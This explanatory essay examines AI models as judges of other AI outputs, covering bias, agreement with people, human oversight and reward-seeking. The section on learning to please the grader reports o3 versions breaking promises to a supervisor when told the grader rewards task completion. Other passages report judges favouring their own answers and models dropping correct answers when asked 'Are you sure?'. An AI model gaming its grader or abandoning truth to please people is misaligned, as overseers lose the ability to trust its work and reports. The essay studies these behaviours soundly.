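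AI judges don't get impatient, but they can still be biased. Language models learn from text that people wrote, and developers often train them further on people's votes. The models could have picked up people's biases and acquired others of their own.

### Agreement with people

Researchers mostly test an AI judge by comparing its verdicts with people's. In *Validating LLMs in social science*, Desai, Card and Jacobs (2026) found 50 tasks for which papers in eight leading journals used a language model to measure a social concept. The papers compared the model's results with people's annotations or survey answers for 30 of these tasks and reported no validation for eight.

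Agreement with people is weak evidence that an AI judge is unbiased. Bavaresco and colleagues point out that people and models may agree because they share a bias.

Agreement also varies enormously by task. These are some of Bavaresco and colleagues' results for GPT-4o, measured by Cohen's kappa:

| What people judged | GPT-4o and people | One person and the whole group |
|---|---|---|
| Which answer follows an instruction | 0.84 | not reported |
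| The same, with deliberately misleading pairs | 0.58 | not reported |
| Whether a summary is faithful to its source | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Medical safety | 0.01 | not reported |
| Whether a conversation is safe | −0.24 | 0.27 |

GPT-4o agreed with the group almost as well as a single person did when judging summaries, but when judging the safety of conversations, it agreed with people less often than chance would predict. Models sometimes refused to judge sensitive material, and the researchers replaced those refusals with random verdicts. That would pull kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, towards 0, but it doesn't explain a negative value.

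On tasks with graded scores, all the models agreed more with non-experts than with experts. Bavaresco and colleagues tentatively suggest that non-experts rely more on surface features, which models also pick up. If so, a developer who tests a judge against cheap crowd ratings will overestimate how well it can assess expert work. The models also agreed more with people about human-written text than about AI-written text, but developers mostly want AI judges to assess AI-written text.

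These models date from 2024, but newer judges show a similar contrast between factual tasks and matters of taste. In *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 judged whether two database entries describe the same thing, and reached a kappa of 0.87 with the consensus of two people. For *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven students read 60 pairs of short stories, each with one story from a model trained to reason at length before answering and one from a model without that training. The students gave 55.2% of their votes to the reasoning models' stories, but an AI judge preferred those stories in 98.3% of the pairs.

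Those two percentages exaggerate the difference. The judge gives one verdict per pair, so a slight but consistent advantage can produce a figure near 100%, while every dissenting vote lowers the students' figure. But if each student independently had a 55.2% chance of choosing the reasoning model's story, a majority of the seven would choose it in only about 61% of pairs. For the 20 pairs from the Chinese company DeepSeek, the judge preferred the reasoning model 95% of the time and the students only 42.9%.

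This judge had seemed sound beforehand because its scores for an older collection of stories had a correlation of 0.64 with people's average ratings. Those stories differed more in quality, so a judge could do well by telling good from bad. The students hardly agreed with each other about the new stories (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.07), so no judge that gives one verdict per pair could have matched them all. The researchers' checks suggested that the students had different tastes, not that they were careless.

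### Whether AI judges beat individual people

Some studies suggest that AI judges do better than people on the items people dispute most. He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, show that much of this advantage comes from an unfair comparison. Researchers typically compare the AI judge's ratings with the median of several people's ratings, but compare people's ratings with each other in pairs. A median reduces the effect of individual quirks, so almost anyone's ratings will match it more closely than they match another person's.

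He and colleagues made the comparison fairer by taking one person out of the panel and comparing that person with the median of the rest. They did this for ratings of code summaries, code readability, and the messages programmers write to explain a change. In all three cases, the best AI judge from the original study agreed with the panel less overall than the person did.

The judges still seemed to beat people on some disputed items, but those items were chosen because the panel disagreed about them, which is bound to make the panel's members, but not an outsider, look bad. When He and colleagues put a person in the outsider's place, that person gained the same apparent advantage over the panel on disputed code summaries. They also tried Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 as judges and found no consistent improvement over older judges, so a more capable model isn't necessarily a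 better judge.

### Self-preference and presentation

An AI judge may favour its own answers, but this is hard to establish because a strong model's answers may really be better. Yang and colleagues therefore compared only answers of roughly equal quality, those that their two scoring models had rated within 0.25 points of each other on a scale from 0 to 10. Each of 20 models then chose between its own answer and another model's. The models saw every pair in both orders, and a choice counted only if it was the same both times. As a baseline, the researchers measured how often the model chose one particular answer when both came from other models.

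Eight models favoured their own answers when judging, nine favoured other models' answers, and three showed almost no bias. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer 74.1% of the time, compared with a baseline of 43.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own 19.3% of the time, against a baseline of 42.2%. More capable models were not reliably fairer. Having the judges choose separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity reduced the bias by 31.5% on average.

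The weak point is that AI models also decided which answers were equally good. If they underrated LongCat's answers, LongCat may have been partly justified in preferring its own. As a check, three experts grouped 1,000 answers by quality. They agreed with the models' classification of pairs 79.8% of the time, although these cases were deliberately hard.

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed writing style from the comparison by having ten models each choose 20 ingredients for a story from the same list of 200 ready-made sentences. The models then rated one another's choices from 1 to 7 without knowing who had made them. They no longer favoured their own once the researchers accounted for the quality of the choices and excluded two judges whose ratings mostly fell on two adjacent scores. But a set of ingredients averaged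 about 4.9 points when the researchers labelled it "your own selection", compared with 4.5 when the label named "another language model", and this difference held even when the label was false.

So it helps to hide the author from AI judges as well as from people. But a judge may still prefer prose like its own, which would make the two studies' results compatible. A developer whose system loses for this reason has the same reason to complain whether or not the judge recognized its own work.

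AI judges also respond to presentation. EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites* (2026) reports a study in which GPT-4o often changed its verdict when researchers rewrote an answer as a comprehensive list. The researchers started with cases where the model had contradicted a unanimous human verdict, so the rate may be lower for ordinary answers. People are steadier in some respects. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) reports that adding short markers to otherwise identical answers, such as an appeal to majority opinion, changed AI judges' scores, while people's average ratings stayed within 0.3 points.

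Using several judges can help if their biases differ. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites evidence that a jury of smaller models from different companies can reduce bias, but also that models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Models*, had a second model check the first one's reasoning before giving the final verdict. GPT-4o was best at correcting for appeals to authority or popular opinion, and GLM-5 at correcting for flattery, so a developer would need to know which bias to expect.

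### Whose norms an AI judge follows

An AI judge can agree well with one group of people and badly with another. *Jury Duty* (Lee, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 626 AI-generated images of food, fashion, buildings and similar subjects, half with American content and half with mainland Chinese content. Five American and five Chinese raters, all familiar with both cultures, answered an evaluative question about each image on a scale from 1 to 5. Such judgments can depend on culture. Convenience-store food, for example, suggests low quality to many Americans but has a reputation in China for being fresh and reliable.

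Raters within each group agreed well, with an alpha of 0.86 for the Americans and 0.74 for the Chinese raters. The correlation between the two groups' average ratings was −0.12, so images that the Americans rated higher tended to get slightly lower ratings from the Chinese raters. The groups' average ratings for an image differed by a mean of 1.77 points. Both groups recognized which culture the images showed, so they disagreed about quality rather than content.

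Lee and colleagues designed the questions to divide Americans and Chinese people, so the −0.12 doesn't measure how much the two groups disagree in general. Even on these questions, both groups rated 227 of the images highly and 39 poorly, while the other 360 were contested.

Averaging all ten raters' scores would hide this division. If the American raters give an image a 2 and the Chinese raters give it a 4, the average is 3. An AI judge that also gives it a 3 would appear perfectly accurate, even though it matches neither group's rating.

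Six AI judges, three from American and three from Chinese developers, then rated the same images. The table gives the average distance between their ratings and each group's:

| Images | Distance from American raters | Distance from Chinese raters |
|---|---|---|
| American | 0.87 | 1.10 |
| Chinese | 1.83 | 0.94 |
| All | 1.37 | 1.03 |

Overall, the judges' ratings were closer to those of the Chinese raters, partly because the judges rarely gave low scores. Only 6% to 16% of their ratings were 1 or 2, depending on the model. The Americans rated many of the Chinese images poorly and the Chinese raters were more generous, so a judge that avoids low scores will end up nearer the Chinese raters. A judge that gave every image a 4 would seem to have the same leaning, even without any information about either culture. If the Americans had been the more generous raters of a different set of images,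 the judges might well have leaned the other way, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the direction depends on their choice of items.

They argue that the judges lean toward the Chinese raters even after their avoidance of low scores is corrected. When told to answer as an American would, five of the six judges still rated Chinese images more like the Chinese raters. Showing the judges five example ratings by Americans didn't help either. But the instruction did little to stop the judges from avoiding low scores. On images that Americans had rated 2 or below, the judges gave a 1 or 2 at most 27% of the time, even with the most effective instruction. The remaining lean may therefore also come from avoiding low scores.

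The judge's country of origin made little difference. On Chinese images, both American and Chinese models were closer to the Chinese raters, and the Chinese models were only slightly closer than the American ones. A company can't assume that a judge built in its own country will follow its customers' norms. Lee and colleagues recommend reporting a judge's agreement with each group separately. Their study had only ten raters from two countries, but that advice would be sensible even if the models leaned toward Chinese raters only on these images.

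### People as the evidence

Developers may eventually fix these faults. Several arguments for keeping people involved would still apply to a much better AI judge. One of them concerns evidence:

- **P1.** Some qualities, such as being funny or comforting, consist in how an audience responds.
- **P2.** Evidence of how an audience responds has to come from that audience.
- **Conclusion.** To find out whether an output has these qualities, someone has to ask its audience.

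The best objection to P2 is that it confuses having a response with predicting one. An AI judge that has learned from thousands of bereaved people's reactions may be better than a paid evaluator at predicting how the next family will take a condolence note, since the evaluator isn't bereaved and is also guessing.

This is a good objection to relying on paid evaluators, but an AI judge's predictions still have to be checked against people's actual reactions. The AI judge that matched people's opinions of older stories failed on new ones, and only the students' votes revealed the failure. Audiences also change, as Arena's voters did when they began to reject more answers, and a judge trained on past reactions can't detect such a change on its own.

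The check can fail if the audience starts to follow the judge. Prewitt (2024), in *Will AI Improve Exponentially At Value Judgments?*, warns that AI could seem to improve rapidly at judging art or morals merely because people adopt its opinions. Suppose an AI judge correctly predicts 70% of readers' choices. If readers see its verdicts before choosing, and half of those who would have disagreed go along with them, its accuracy rises to 85% although the judge hasn't changed. Testers should therefore compare a judge's verdicts with responses from people who haven't seen them.

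Prewitt also denies that people's responses determine whether art is good, since "the art people like is not necessarily good." The argument is therefore stronger for comfort and humour than for literary merit.

### A right to set the criteria

A different argument concerns the people who live with the results:

- **P1.** Evaluation criteria contain value judgements that no test can settle.
- **P2.** Developers use the scores to shape systems that affect other people's lives.
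- **P3.** People should have a say in value judgements that seriously affect them.
- **Conclusion.** The people whom a system affects should have a say in the criteria.

A critic may argue that AI could represent people better than they represent themselves. If a housing charity invites tenants to help write a rubric for its chatbot, the ten who come may be unlike the rest. A language model given every message tenants have sent could draft a rubric that more tenants would approve of.

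That may be true, but having a say is different from having one's opinion predicted correctly. Prewitt observes that people accept some decisions, right or wrong, because they accept someone's authority to make them. Presidential elections work this way, so even a perfectly accurate opinion poll would not replace one. The tenants could adopt the model's draft, which might save them a lot of work, but they need a real opportunity to reject it.

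This right has limits. Tenants can decide that deadlines matter more than a friendly tone, but they can't decide what date a deadline falls on. The argument also doesn't require tenants to mark any answers, and an AI judge could apply the criteria once tenants have settled them.

### Someone to answer for the decision

The remaining argument is about responsibility:

- **P1.** Decisions that rely on scores, such as releasing a medical chatbot, can seriously harm people.
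- **P2.** Someone must answer for such a decision, which includes giving reasons, accepting blame and making amends.
- **P3.** An AI judge can give reasons, but it can't accept blame or make amends.
- **Conclusion.** A person or an organization must answer for the decision.

Regulators seem to share this concern. According to *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), the EU's AI Act and the risk framework from NIST, the US standards agency, both treat human oversight as a primary safeguard when the stakes are high.

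A company can answer for its machines without having anyone inspect each result. A brewery, for example, is responsible for a cracked bottle even if only a scanner checked it. The argument is therefore about who takes responsibility, not who does the checking.

It also gives a reason to distrust nominal oversight. An employee who must approve 2,000 answers in an eight-hour day has about 14 seconds for each. The employee can do little to make the answers safe in that time, but is easy to blame if one causes harm. Whoever is held responsible for a decision needs enough time and information to understand it, and the power to stop it.

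Supervisors can't rely on questioning a system in place of understanding it. *Agentic Scaffolding* suggests that models trained on human approval may treat a request to reconsider as a sign that they were wrong. A supervisor who asks "Are you sure?" may therefore lead a model to abandon a correct answer.

### Approval of convincing errors

The case for relying on people less is also strong. According to *Phantom Evidence* (2026), people usually assume that a scientific claim is probably true if it looks convincing. This works only as long as convincing claims tend to be true, but developers train generative AI to produce outputs that people find plausible. The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) adds that evaluators who don't understand an answer may mark it down when it is right, or reward it when it only looks right.

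Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested people in this position. They recruited high-school graduates, who knew some science but generally not enough to solve problems from a very difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. Each person judged the AI's answers to eight problems, four of them right and four wrong, and earned a bonus for every correct judgement. Some saw only the answers, and others also saw some kind of explanation. The acceptance rates for wrong answers follow from the accuracy figures in the paper:

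| Shown with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| The model's full reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% |
| An argument for the answer | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% |

People who saw only the answers judged them correctly 54% of the time, little better than chance. Palod and colleagues conclude that only seeing arguments on both sides helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. With 25 people in each group, each rate for wrong answers comes from about 100 judgements, so the 11-point difference between 58% and 47% has a margin of error of about ±14 points. People who saw the full reasoning were right 60% of the time overall, as often as those who saw arguments on both sides. The experiment provides much stronger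 evidence that people accept wrong answers they can't check than that showing them both sides solves the problem.

AI judges can help experts by pointing to possible mistakes, because an expert can check a reported problem faster than a whole paper. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) tested AI systems on real astrophysics papers. For all but two of the systems, fewer than 9% of the problems they reported in unaltered papers were clearly false. But a low rate of false alarms doesn't show how many mistakes a system missed.

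### Deference to machine suggestions

Even people who could find an error themselves may not look for it once a machine has given its opinion. Shaw and Nave's *Thinking-Fast, Slow, and Artificial* describes three experiments with 1,372 people, in which participants could consult a chatbot while solving reasoning puzzles. The researchers secretly controlled whether the chatbot was right. According to Wharton Executive Education (2026), correct advice raised accuracy by 25 percentage points among participants who consulted the chatbot, and wrong advice lowered it by 15. Futurism's *Just Giving Up* reports that in one of the experiments, with 359 people, participants followed correct advice 92.7% of the time and wrong advice 79.8% of the time.

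Consulting the chatbot improves people's average accuracy as long as it is right more than 37.5% of the time, because accuracy rises 25 points when it is right and falls 15 when it is wrong. Someone who wants correct answers to puzzles may reasonably accept that. But people check an AI judge to catch its mistakes, and these participants seldom caught the chatbot's.

Experience only partly protects people from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 40 mammograms, 12 of them with a deliberately wrong AI suggestion. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

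The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI assistance. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra work or if they had a favourable view of AI.

This deference can make an AI system look better than it is. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), 410 people labelled texts for subjective tasks, and some of them saw a model's suggestions. The suggestions didn't make people faster, but they made them more confident and moved their labels towards the model's. Models then scored much higher against these assisted labels than against labels from people who had worked alone. A developer who validates an AI judge against labels influenced by its own suggestions is partly measuring how well the judge agrees with itself.

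The simplest protection is to have people record their own verdict before they see the AI's. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a multilingual data set, showed annotators the model's output only after they had made an initial judgement. The drawback is that people may then ignore good advice. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI judge's assessments of teaching videos and noticed 44% of the deliberately planted errors. They revised their own ratings in 21% of cases when the AI was wrong and in 17% when it was right, so they mostly resisted its errors but also made little use of its correct assessments.

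### Learning to please the grader

All these experiments treat the system's outputs as fixed, but during training the system adapts to whatever scores it, which developers call the grader. A system that has learned to do what its developers want will behave the same as one that has learned to do whatever the grader rewards, as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell them apart. They made two copies of a model and trained each on a different set of invented documents. One set said that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other set swapped these preferences. Both copies then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a task. The researchers call the model *reward-seeking*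 if the copies' behaviour follows what they have learned about the grader.

They tested versions of OpenAI's model o3 from different stages of one training run. A late version broke its promise 87% of the time if the documents said the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time if they said it rewards honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, which suggests that the training itself made the model more responsive to the grader. On 14 coding tests, the late version also sided more with the grader over harmless matters, such as which quotation marks to use.

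These versions of o3 had no safety training, and the documents were false, so the percentages don't show how often released models break promises. Højmark and colleagues expect the problem to grow as developers train models for longer, because guessing what the grader rewards helps in almost every task.

The grader in this training was automatic, so replacing people with AI judges would only change what the model learns to exploit. A model trained on an AI judge's scores may learn to write comprehensive lists instead of the flattery it might learn from people's votes. Developers can keep some tests out of training and see whether the scores on those rise too. That works only if the model can't guess what the hidden tests reward, which becomes harder to ensure as models improve. Outcomes that nobody scored during training, such as whether tenants met their deadlines, are harder to game.

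### Dividing the work

An AI judge is most useful when there are too many outputs for people to read. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes 21 AI judges that monitor MagicSchool, an AI product used by millions of teachers. At first, only 0.6% of the judges' warnings were correct, so staff had to read more than 160 to find one real failure. The team adjusted each judge using 12 to 79 clear violations that people had reviewed. Afterwards, 49% of the warnings were correct, and the judges still caught every egregious failure in the test.

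That last result is limited evidence of reliability, because a judge that misses a fifth of all failures would still catch 12 out of 12 about 7% of the time. Subtler failures are also harder to catch than egregious ones. In *UDHRBench* (2026), a test of whether answers respect human rights, three of four AI judges missed more violations than they wrongly reported. One of them, Fanar, missed about 20 for every false alarm with one set of instructions.

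People who review only the warnings will never find such failures, so they should also read a random sample of the answers the judge has passed. Suppose the charity's judge passes 9,800 of 10,000 answers. If advisers read a random 300 of these and find no serious errors, they can be fairly confident that fewer than 1% of the passed answers contain one. That could still leave nearly 98 answers with serious errors. If one of those errors could lead to a tenant losing their home, the charity needs a larger sample or a different safeguard.

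When an adviser and the AI judge disagree, the adviser may be wrong, as the physicists' answer key sometimes was. The disagreement is a reason to check the lease or the law. If they disagree about tone, there may be nothing to check, and the charity should ask tenants.

The table applies this division to the main kinds of quality:

| Quality | What settles it | What an AI judge can do | What people should decide or audit |
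|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting a formal rule, such as a word limit | A program that applies the rule | Suggest cases the program might get wrong | Whether the rule captures what they want |
| Factual accuracy | A record, measurement or proof | Compare claims with sources and point out conflicts | Which sources to trust, and a random sample of the claims it passed |
| Clarity | Whether the intended readers understand and can use the text | Find undefined terms and ambiguous sentences | Who the readers are, and a test with some of them |
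| Quality of expert work | Results in practice and experts' reasons | Apply a rubric and report possible errors | The rubric and its weights, and cases where experts and the judge disagree |
| Harmlessness | Facts about consequences, together with a view of what counts as harm | Screen large numbers of outputs | The definition of harm, with the people affected, and a sample of what the judge passed |
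| Warmth, humour or comfort | The responses of the intended audience | Predict the responses and remove weak candidates | Which audience matters, and fresh responses from people who haven't seen the judge's verdict |
| Literary merit | No agreed test; readers' reasons and lasting admiration are evidence | Point out clichés and contradictions in the plot | Their own verdict, after reading the work |
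| Fitness for release | A decision about acceptable risks | Show how the result changes with different weights | The weights and the decision, for which a named person or organization answers |
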